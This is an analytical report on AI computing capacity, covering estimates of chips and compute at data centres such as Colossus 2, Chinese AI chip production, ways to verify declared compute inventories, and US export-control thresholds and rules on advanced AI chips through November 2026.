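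Colossus 2, the data centre in Tennessee that Elon Musk's xAI started, had about 946 megawatts of computing power in September 2026. It still had that in November, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed it second to Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037. These figures cover only the computing equipment, so the calculation leaves out PUE:

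946,000,000 / (700 × 1.82) ≈ 743,000 H100s.

Dividing by 1.14 as well would wrongly remove about 91,000 chips.

But a site that opened this recently is unlikely to be full of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 2,090 watts per GB200, including its share of other computing equipment. It allows 1,453 watts per H100, more than the 1,274 in the older formula. The next table converts 946 megawatts into numbers of chips using these values and the power and chip counts in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its data on individual sites.

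| Chip | Watts per chip | H100e per chip | Chips on 946 MW | H100e on 946 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, older formula | 1,274 | 1.00 | 743,000 | 743,000 |
| H100, newer allowance | 1,453 | 1.00 | 651,000 | 651,000 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 453,000 | 1,145,000 |
| B300, as at OpenAI's Abilene site | 2,044 | 2.53 | 463,000 | 1,171,000 |
| TPU v7, as at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site | 1,672 | 2.33 | 566,000 | 1,320,000 |
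| Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 1,086,000 | 713,000 |
| Ascend 910C and 910B, as at Huawei's Horinger site | 1,512 | 0.72 | 625,000 | 451,000 |

The same power supports almost three times as much compute with TPU v7s as with Huawei's chips. The New Carlisle site, where most or all of the chips are Trainium2s, draws more power than the Abilene site but has less compute (818,000 H100e, compared with 1,019,000).

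Published comparisons suggest that Colossus 2 contains chips like the GB200. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that Huawei's Horinger site has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that site at 81,000 H100e. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 1.16 million H100e, 56 per cent more than the H100 calculation gives. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had earlier projected 1.4 million for 2026.

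Even with a good power estimate, a wrong guess about which chips a site holds can make the compute estimate wrong. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. It had first assumed that the site held only Ascend 910Cs, then changed this to a mixture that included more than 80,000 NVIDIA H20s.

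Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For Colossus 2, that means a range of 676 to 1,324 megawatts, which would be 0.8 to 1.6 million H100e if the chips were GB200s. Epoch AI often infers power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. When it knows how many chips are installed, it calculates the power from them instead, so using that power to estimate the number of chips would only return the original count.

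### World and company totals

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates this to 8 January 2026 and puts the chips' power needs at over 10 gigawatts. The power figure seems to cover only the chips, since 15 million H100s at 700 watts each would need 10.5 gigawatts. The data centres around them would need roughly twice as much.

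Epoch AI has since raised the cumulative total to about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, including more than 10 million sold that year. NVIDIA made over 13 million of the total. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips and quarters have 90% ranges that extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The world total should be somewhat more accurate, because NVIDIA's part is the best documented and errors for different makers partly cancel out. The count leaves out smaller makers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's compute, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. With sales growing this fast, the total for late 2026 must be well above 20 million.

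Company totals depend on whether the analyst counts the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. To divide NVIDIA's sales among them, Epoch AI starts from NVIDIA's statements that its largest customers provide about half its data-centre revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates and capital spending to set each company's share, such as 21 per cent for Microsoft and 13 per cent for Meta in 2025.

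Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five AI developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate, million H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

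Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 31 per cent of the world total. These numbers can't be added to the owners' totals, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their AI laboratories use only about 13 per cent of the world total, by the figures above. The rest of what they own serves cloud customers and other parts of the two companies.

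Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to 1.74 million H100e using NVIDIA's mix of sales in the preceding years. As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's cloud spending by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

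### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI collected four estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, from SemiAnalysis, the broker Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. The table converts them to H100e, counting each Ascend 910B as 0.35 and each 910C as 0.77, the averages in Epoch AI's own estimate.

| Source | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 556,000 |
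| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 392,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | 231,000 for the 910C alone |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of all types | – | 70,000 to 154,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI's 90% range is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, which excludes the other analysts' lower totals. Epoch AI gives more weight to SemiAnalysis because that firm explains its estimate in the most detail. Bernstein counts only 13% fewer chips than SemiAnalysis but estimates 29% less compute, because more of the chips it counts are the slower 910B. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei also used dies from TSMC and imported HBM.

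Differences in per-chip throughput explain little of the disagreement. Epoch AI assumes 780 to 800 TFLOP/s for the 910C at 16 bits. Using Huawei's figure of 752 TFLOP/s would lower the 910C's contribution by about 5 per cent, and using the matrix units' figure of 708 TFLOP/s would lower it by about 10 per cent.

By SemiAnalysis's figures, SMIC has enough wafer capacity to supply the 910Cs in its estimate, even at a low yield. Each 910C has two dies, so the estimate requires about 1.46 million working dies. A wafer holds about 80 dies of that size, so Huawei would need 3,800 wafers a month at a yield of 40 per cent, or 7,600 at 20 per cent. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. It concludes that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else.

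Forecasts for 2026 and later differ mainly over memory. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of 910Cs to about 600,000 in 2026. Those chips would equal about 460,000 H100e and need 77 million gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei that year and to get nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would make its output about 200 times Huawei's. At that ratio, if Huawei made 460,000 H100e, NVIDIA would have to make about 90 million, more than four times the world's stock at the end of 2025. The memory forecast therefore implies that Huawei will make far fewer chips than Bloomberg reported it planned to, unless it can draw on stocks of foreign HBM that the forecast leaves out.

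For 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times and NVIDIA's lead in compute per gigabyte to widen to nine times. Compute per gigabyte would then matter almost as much as memory, and NVIDIA's output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of NVIDIA's output.

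Cambricon's count is more certain because its annual report gives unit sales. After subtracting small chips for other uses, Epoch AI estimates about 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025. These chips add about 29,000 H100e, or 38,000 using the higher reported figure for 16-bit performance.

China's chip output also differs from the compute available in China, because Chinese companies have bought large numbers of H20s. Epoch AI does not explicitly model smuggled chips.

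### Checking a declared inventory

Some laws already require companies to report compute, and proposed treaties would require countries to do so. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

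The number of chips that such a threshold represents also depends on the number format. 10²⁰ operations per second is about 50,500 H100s at dense 8-bit rates and about 101,000 at 16-bit rates. A declared inventory limits how much training its owner could have done. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 29 days on 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, so a company with that inventory could not truthfully report ten such runs in one month.

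Suppose a company declares 500,000 H100s at a site with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for computing. The chips would need 637 to 727 megawatts, depending on the overhead. The remainder could run another 150,000 to 240,000 H100s, or it could be spare capacity. If the power estimate is 1.4 times too high, the declared chips would use nearly all the electricity. If it is too low by the same factor, the site could hold over 400,000 undeclared chips. An electricity meter would remove most of this uncertainty, but it would not measure how much power idle equipment could draw.

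An inspector inside the building can count the modules, read their model and serial numbers, and run a speed test on some of them. These checks would expose a declaration that listed GB200s as H100s, which would understate the site's compute by more than a third if the declared H100s would draw the same total power as the actual chips. Checking a random sample is often enough. If 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing or of the wrong type, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. However, sampling declared chips cannot reveal a second, undeclared building.

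An inspector would look for undeclared chips by comparing the owners' declarations with the maker's shipments. This requires records that only the maker and its suppliers hold: how many wafers they started, how many dies passed testing, which units they disabled and how many chips they still have in stock. A maker could hide many chips by understating its yield. On 10,000 wafers with 80 Ascend-sized dies each, reporting a yield of 40 per cent when the true figure was 50 would conceal 80,000 dies, enough for 40,000 Ascend 910Cs. Inspectors could make this harder by counting the rejected dies and checking the result against HBM purchases.

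Ansari examined 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on compute. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Power monitoring is also usable now for coarse detection, although no published study gives its rate of false alarms. Infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Other proposals include registries of individual chips, licences that a chip needs to keep working, and counters on the chip that record the number of operations it has performed.

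The H100 already has counters for debugging, but its firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat. One alternative is to add up to 10,000 small security blocks to each chip. Each block would need just under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has built a working prototype of these on-chip meters. Developing them could take 18 months to four years, and it could take another four years before enough chips had them. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on records, electricity meters and inspections.

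## Export rules that use throughput, area and transistor counts

The United States uses throughput, die area and transistor count to help decide whether a chip needs an export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added these measures to its export rules since 2022. The rules mainly target China, because the US government expects advanced AI chips to strengthen China's armed forces.

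According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the first version of the rules, from October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 met both conditions. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which used essentially the same silicon with slower links, so Chinese customers could still buy chips with nearly the same arithmetic throughput.

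BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models almost as well as the ones it had restricted. It revised the rule, effective November 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The new version replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by silicon area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

### Total processing performance and performance density

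TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it multiplies:

**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length**

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its dense rate in TFLOP/s or TOPS multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip therefore reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits or 600 TOPS at 8 bits. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) contains the current definitions. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip supports several number formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, using the highest rate that the maker claims in its manual or brochure and excluding any speedup from sparsity.

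The second measure is

**performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

Under entry 3A090 in the US list of controlled goods, BIS sorts data-centre chips into a strict group, 3A090.a, and a milder one, 3A090.b. The table shows how the two measures work together.

| TPP | Dense 16-bit rate, TFLOP/s | Density outside both groups | Density for 3A090.b | Density for 3A090.a |
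|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Under 100 | Any | – | – |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 100 to 150 | Under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 150 to 300 | Under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | 300 or more | – | – | Any |

Exporters of some chips in the milder group can notify BIS before the sale instead of applying for a full licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

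The next table applies the rule to the A100, the H100 and three chips that NVIDIA offered in China after the 2023 revision.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit rate, TOPS | TPP | Die area, mm² | Performance density | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | None |
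| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | None |

Each of the three newer chips is just below one of the limits. The H20's TPP is 1.3 per cent under 2,400, the L20's density is about 2 per cent under 3.2, and the L2's TPP is 3.5 per cent under 1,600, below which density no longer matters.

The A100's TPP is only 4 per cent above 4,800, but a slightly slower A100 would still need a licence. At a TPP just under 4,800, its density would be 5.8, which is in the milder group. The A100 would have to lose more than half its throughput to leave both groups.

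A measured rate can show that a chip needs a licence, regardless of what its maker claims. The tester who got 550 TFLOP/s from the fictional accelerator used dense 16-bit numbers, so the chip's TPP is at least 8,800, well above the threshold of 4,800.

### Why area is in the rule and which dies count

If BIS limited only TPP, at 4,800, a designer could split the H100's circuits across four dies with a TPP of 3,958 each. A buyer could then import all four without a licence and link them. The performance density limit prevents this, because each quarter has the same density as the whole chip. The designer would need at least ten pieces to bring each one's TPP below 1,600, and ten small chips need more packages, links and memory connections than one large chip.

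The density limit also forces a maker to use a lot of silicon for little throughput. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 has to stay below a density of 3.2, so it needs more than

2,400 / 3.2 = 750 square millimetres.

At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit drops to 1.6 and the required area jumps to 1,500 square millimetres, far more than the 858 square millimetres a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A data-centre chip with a single die of normal size can therefore reach at most about 150 TFLOP/s at 16 bits without falling under the controls, and the H20 reaches 148. Two dies of the largest printable size would raise the limit only to about 172 TFLOP/s.

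The applicable die area includes every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs. It excludes memory stacks and any silicon made with older, flat transistors, so a maker can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap dies from a much older process. If logic dies are stacked, the area of each layer counts. Disabled units also count, so the full area of the H20's H100-sized die lowers its performance density.

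Applicable die area includes dies with FinFETs even if they do no arithmetic. AMD's MI300X has about 920 square millimetres of compute dies, but its cache and input-output dies also have FinFETs, so its applicable area is about 2,400 square millimetres. The MI300X's TPP of 20,900 puts it in the strict group regardless of its area. A much slower chip with the same dies and a TPP of 3,800 would have a performance density of 1.58, just outside the controls. If only the compute dies counted, its density would be 4.1 and it would be controlled.

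BIS has controlled HBM as a separate product since December 2024. The control covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package. It doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing.

### What a foundry can see

A foundry has to decide whether it may accept an order before the chip exists, often without knowing the clock speed, the number formats or how many dies will share a package. BIS notes that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge even from the file. A separate company often packages the dies, so a customer could order a die that looks harmless by itself and have it packaged into a product that exceeds the limits.

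In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a "red flag". A red flag doesn't ban the sale, but the foundry has to investigate. If it can't resolve its doubts, it should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

A case at TSMC showed how a restricted company could still obtain dies. US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 the press reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. According to Reuters, the die matched those TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Sophgo to its list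 of restricted companies.

The 910B might not have triggered the 2023 warning sign. Nobody has published its transistor count, but at the A100's effective transistor density its 666 square millimetre die would hold about 44 billion. Yet even the slowest 910B falls in the strict group, because its stated peak of 280 TFLOP/s gives it a TPP of 4,480 and a performance density of 6.7.

In its January 2025 explanation, BIS acknowledges that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the limits. It also describes persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Because a dishonest customer can misstate a chip's speed, BIS wanted to rely on facts that manufacturers can check. The foundry can verify the process node immediately, and the foundry and the packaging company can together verify the transistor count.

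### The presumption at 30 billion transistors

The January 2025 rule shifts the burden of proof to the exporter. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in the strict group and is meant for data centres. Unless the company overcomes that presumption, it must get a licence where one is required for such chips.

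A data sheet from a trusted designer is enough if it shows that the chip falls outside the strict group. BIS initially named 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, Apple and Google's parent company. It also created a class of authorised designers, which must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An authorised designer must give the foundry information about itself and its chips, and the foundry reports this information to BIS every quarter.

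For other designers, the foundry can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors if it packages the chip itself outside China and the other embargoed countries. An approved packaging company can also make this attestation, and BIS initially listed 24 of them. The limit stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but the published text gives no separate figure for 2028.

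BIS defines a die's approximated transistor count as "the 'transistor density' of the die multiplied by the area of the die":

**approximated transistor count = process density × die area**

This formula uses the nominal density of the process, not the effective density of the finished die. For a package with several advanced logic dies, the company adds up their transistor counts. The next table shows the silicon area that reaches each limit, using nominal densities of about 29, 91 and 138 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 16, 7 and 5 nm processes.

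| Process | 30 billion | 35 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7 nm | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
| 5 nm | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |

A single 16 nm die of ordinary size can't reach any of these limits, because the area required would exceed the lithography field. At 7 nm, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at well under half the area of the A100. The formula gives about 61 billion for the 910B's die and about 121 billion for a 910C with two such dies, so both chips would far exceed the limits.

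BIS accepts that the formula may give a number far above the true transistor count, as it does for the A100. If the result is below the limit, the company can be confident that the chip passes. For borderline cases, BIS also allows the company to count the transistors in the layout file with standard design software.

### Harmless chips it catches and capable chips it misses

Many chips with more than 30 billion transistors have little to do with AI. Apple's M1 Pro, a laptop processor from 2021, has 33.7 billion on about 245 square millimetres of 5 nm silicon, and the formula gives almost the same number, but its TPP is only a few hundred. Apple can overcome the presumption with its own data sheet because it is an approved designer. A small company in an ineligible country could not do this for a similar processor. Its foundry could not overcome the presumption either until 2027, when the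 limit for packages without HBM rises above the chip's transistor count.

Some powerful chips have fewer than 30 billion transistors. Google's TPU v4 has 22 billion and a TPP of 4,400. The Next Platform estimated its die area at about 563 square millimetres, which would give it a performance density of 7.8 and put it in the strict group. The formula gives about 51 billion transistors for a 7 nm die of that size, so the chip would be over the limit. A count from the layout file would be more accurate, at 22 billion, but the chip would then pass despite its capability.

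Groq's first accelerator could pass by either method. It has 26.8 billion transistors on a 725 square millimetre, 14 nm die, and no HBM. At a nominal density of 29 to 33 million transistors per square millimetre, the formula gives 21 to 24 billion, which is too low because so much of the die is densely packed memory. Groq rates the chip at 750 TOPS for 8-bit work, a TPP of 6,000.

A safer transistor limit would have to be lower. A TPP of 4,800 requires 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which a chip with the TPU v4's 12.5 TFLOP/s per billion transistors could reach with 24 billion. A chip of 270 square millimetres or less can enter the strict group at a TPP of 1,600, which would require only about 8 billion transistors at the same ratio. A limit that low would cover many phone processors.

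A chip that passes the transistor test is no longer presumed to be in the strict group, but it still belongs there if its TPP and density exceed the limits. A foundry that knows this still needs any licence the rules require.

### Redesigned chips and the performance gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the effect of the controls by comparing the best NVIDIA GPU available in the United States with the best one NVIDIA could export. Under the 2025 rules, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved customers in China. That would reduce the ratio to 3.54, the same as the researchers calculated for the original 2022 rule. The B300's advantage in TPP per dollar would shrink from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

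The gap is smaller for many AI workloads. A ratio of 23.6 implies a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, which the chip reaches only with 4-bit numbers. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the B300 is 15 times as fast as the H20 and 2.3 times as fast as the H200. TPP also omits memory bandwidth, and the B300 has only twice as much of it as the H20.

The 23.6-fold gap also applies only if the restricted country has no comparable chips of its own. Huawei states a peak of 752 TFLOP/s for the Ascend 910C, which gives a TPP of about 12,000, five times the H20's. For a Chinese company that can get 910Cs, the gap to the B300 is therefore a factor of 4.7. But Huawei can't make enough of them for everyone. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that its production capacity was 5.3 per cent of NVIDIA's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

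Zhang and colleagues simulated a design with a quarter of the full A100 die's arithmetic capacity. It generated text almost as fast as the full die but processed prompts much more slowly. Its peak would be about 93 TFLOP/s, or a TPP of roughly 1,480, so it would need no licence under 3A090 at any die size. TPP limits therefore restrict training and prompt processing more than text generation.

The US government has also restricted a chip that complied with the published limits. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA that selling the H20 in China would require a licence. NVIDIA reported that the requirement also covered chips matching the H20's memory or link bandwidth. In July the government allowed sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

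The limits also affect some consumer products. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, which is too high for the exemption for chips outside data centres. NVIDIA made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 11 per cent fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

### Industry objections

BIS received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rules and answered many of them when it published the 2023 revision. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could understand the rules, so cautious companies would also stop legal exports. Another put the number of affected parts, programs and technologies in the tens of millions. BIS disagreed that so few people could follow the rules, but it simplified the calculation in 3A090 and added more warning signs to help companies comply.

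A member of Congress passed on a company's concern that the rules were too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. BIS replied that it shared the concern about disadvantaging US companies and had tried to focus the controls. Other commenters wanted more consultation and more time before new rules took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile components for supercomputers.

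Foundries and other companies had also asked for clearer guidance on how to check a chip's performance. In response, BIS offered the transistor count, which uses fixed limits instead of a judgement about the customer's design. The trusted lists are meant to limit the burden of false alarms. BIS expects most designers to need no licence, because the countries eligible for authorised status provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

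Del Sozzo and colleagues object more broadly that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, citing Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery from rival countries. They consider investment in new technology a more reliable way to stay ahead. Their argument is about the long run, so it is compatible with controls slowing competitors for some years.

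### Sales of the H200 to China

The announcement about the H200 became a formal policy in January 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Exporters still need a licence. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second:

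| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X's TPP is less than half a per cent below the limit. Unlike the thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, this policy includes memory bandwidth, so it accounts better for how fast a chip can generate text.

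According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half the amount its maker ships to customers in the United States. To send China 700,000 H200s, NVIDIA would have to ship at least 1.4 million to American customers. The exporter has to certify that the sales won't divert foundry capacity from American customers, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

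Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that an independent laboratory in the United States must verify each product's performance before export. A speed test gives only a lower bound on peak throughput, so the laboratory would also need the unit count and maximum clock to confirm that the TPP is below 21,000. The government also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of advanced AI chips that aren't for the US technology supply chain. The tariff would apply to chips made in Taiwan and bound for China, because they would have to enter the United States for testing.

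Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese AI dependent on American hardware and take revenue from Huawei, as the Atlantic Council describes. Critics reply that access to the best chips is the main advantage the United States still has, since China already has skilled researchers, plenty of data and more electricity. The sales also depend on China, whose internet regulator stopped Chinese companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed the sales.

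### The November 2026 rule

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, and chips already installed may need authorisation if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

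The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP gives 758 chips. The same limit allows about 5,070 H20s, 2,400 A100s or 214 B300s, assuming a TPP of 56,000 per B300. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, 758 H100s would take more than a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

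The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to the United Arab Emirates with an exception for preapproved companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with US headquarters don't need a licence in the first five countries but must report monthly. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before this rule exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies with Chinese parents wherever they were.

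The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that export rules don't cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit authority over such services. That support suggests BIS thought it needed a change in the law.

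The November rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for the most powerful chips worldwide. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The foundry controls of January 2025 remain, in a stricter form. Under their original text, a designer could become authorised after 13 April 2026 only by applying for approved status, and the authorisation ended 180 days after the application unless BIS had approved it. For a designer that applied on 13 April, the authorisation would have expired in October.

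Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Designers from countries outside the eligible group, including Israel, can't become authorised, so their orders face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The rule also changes the presumptions that apply to foundries and packaging companies, so they need to check the current text of 3A090 before relying on the 2025 transistor limits.
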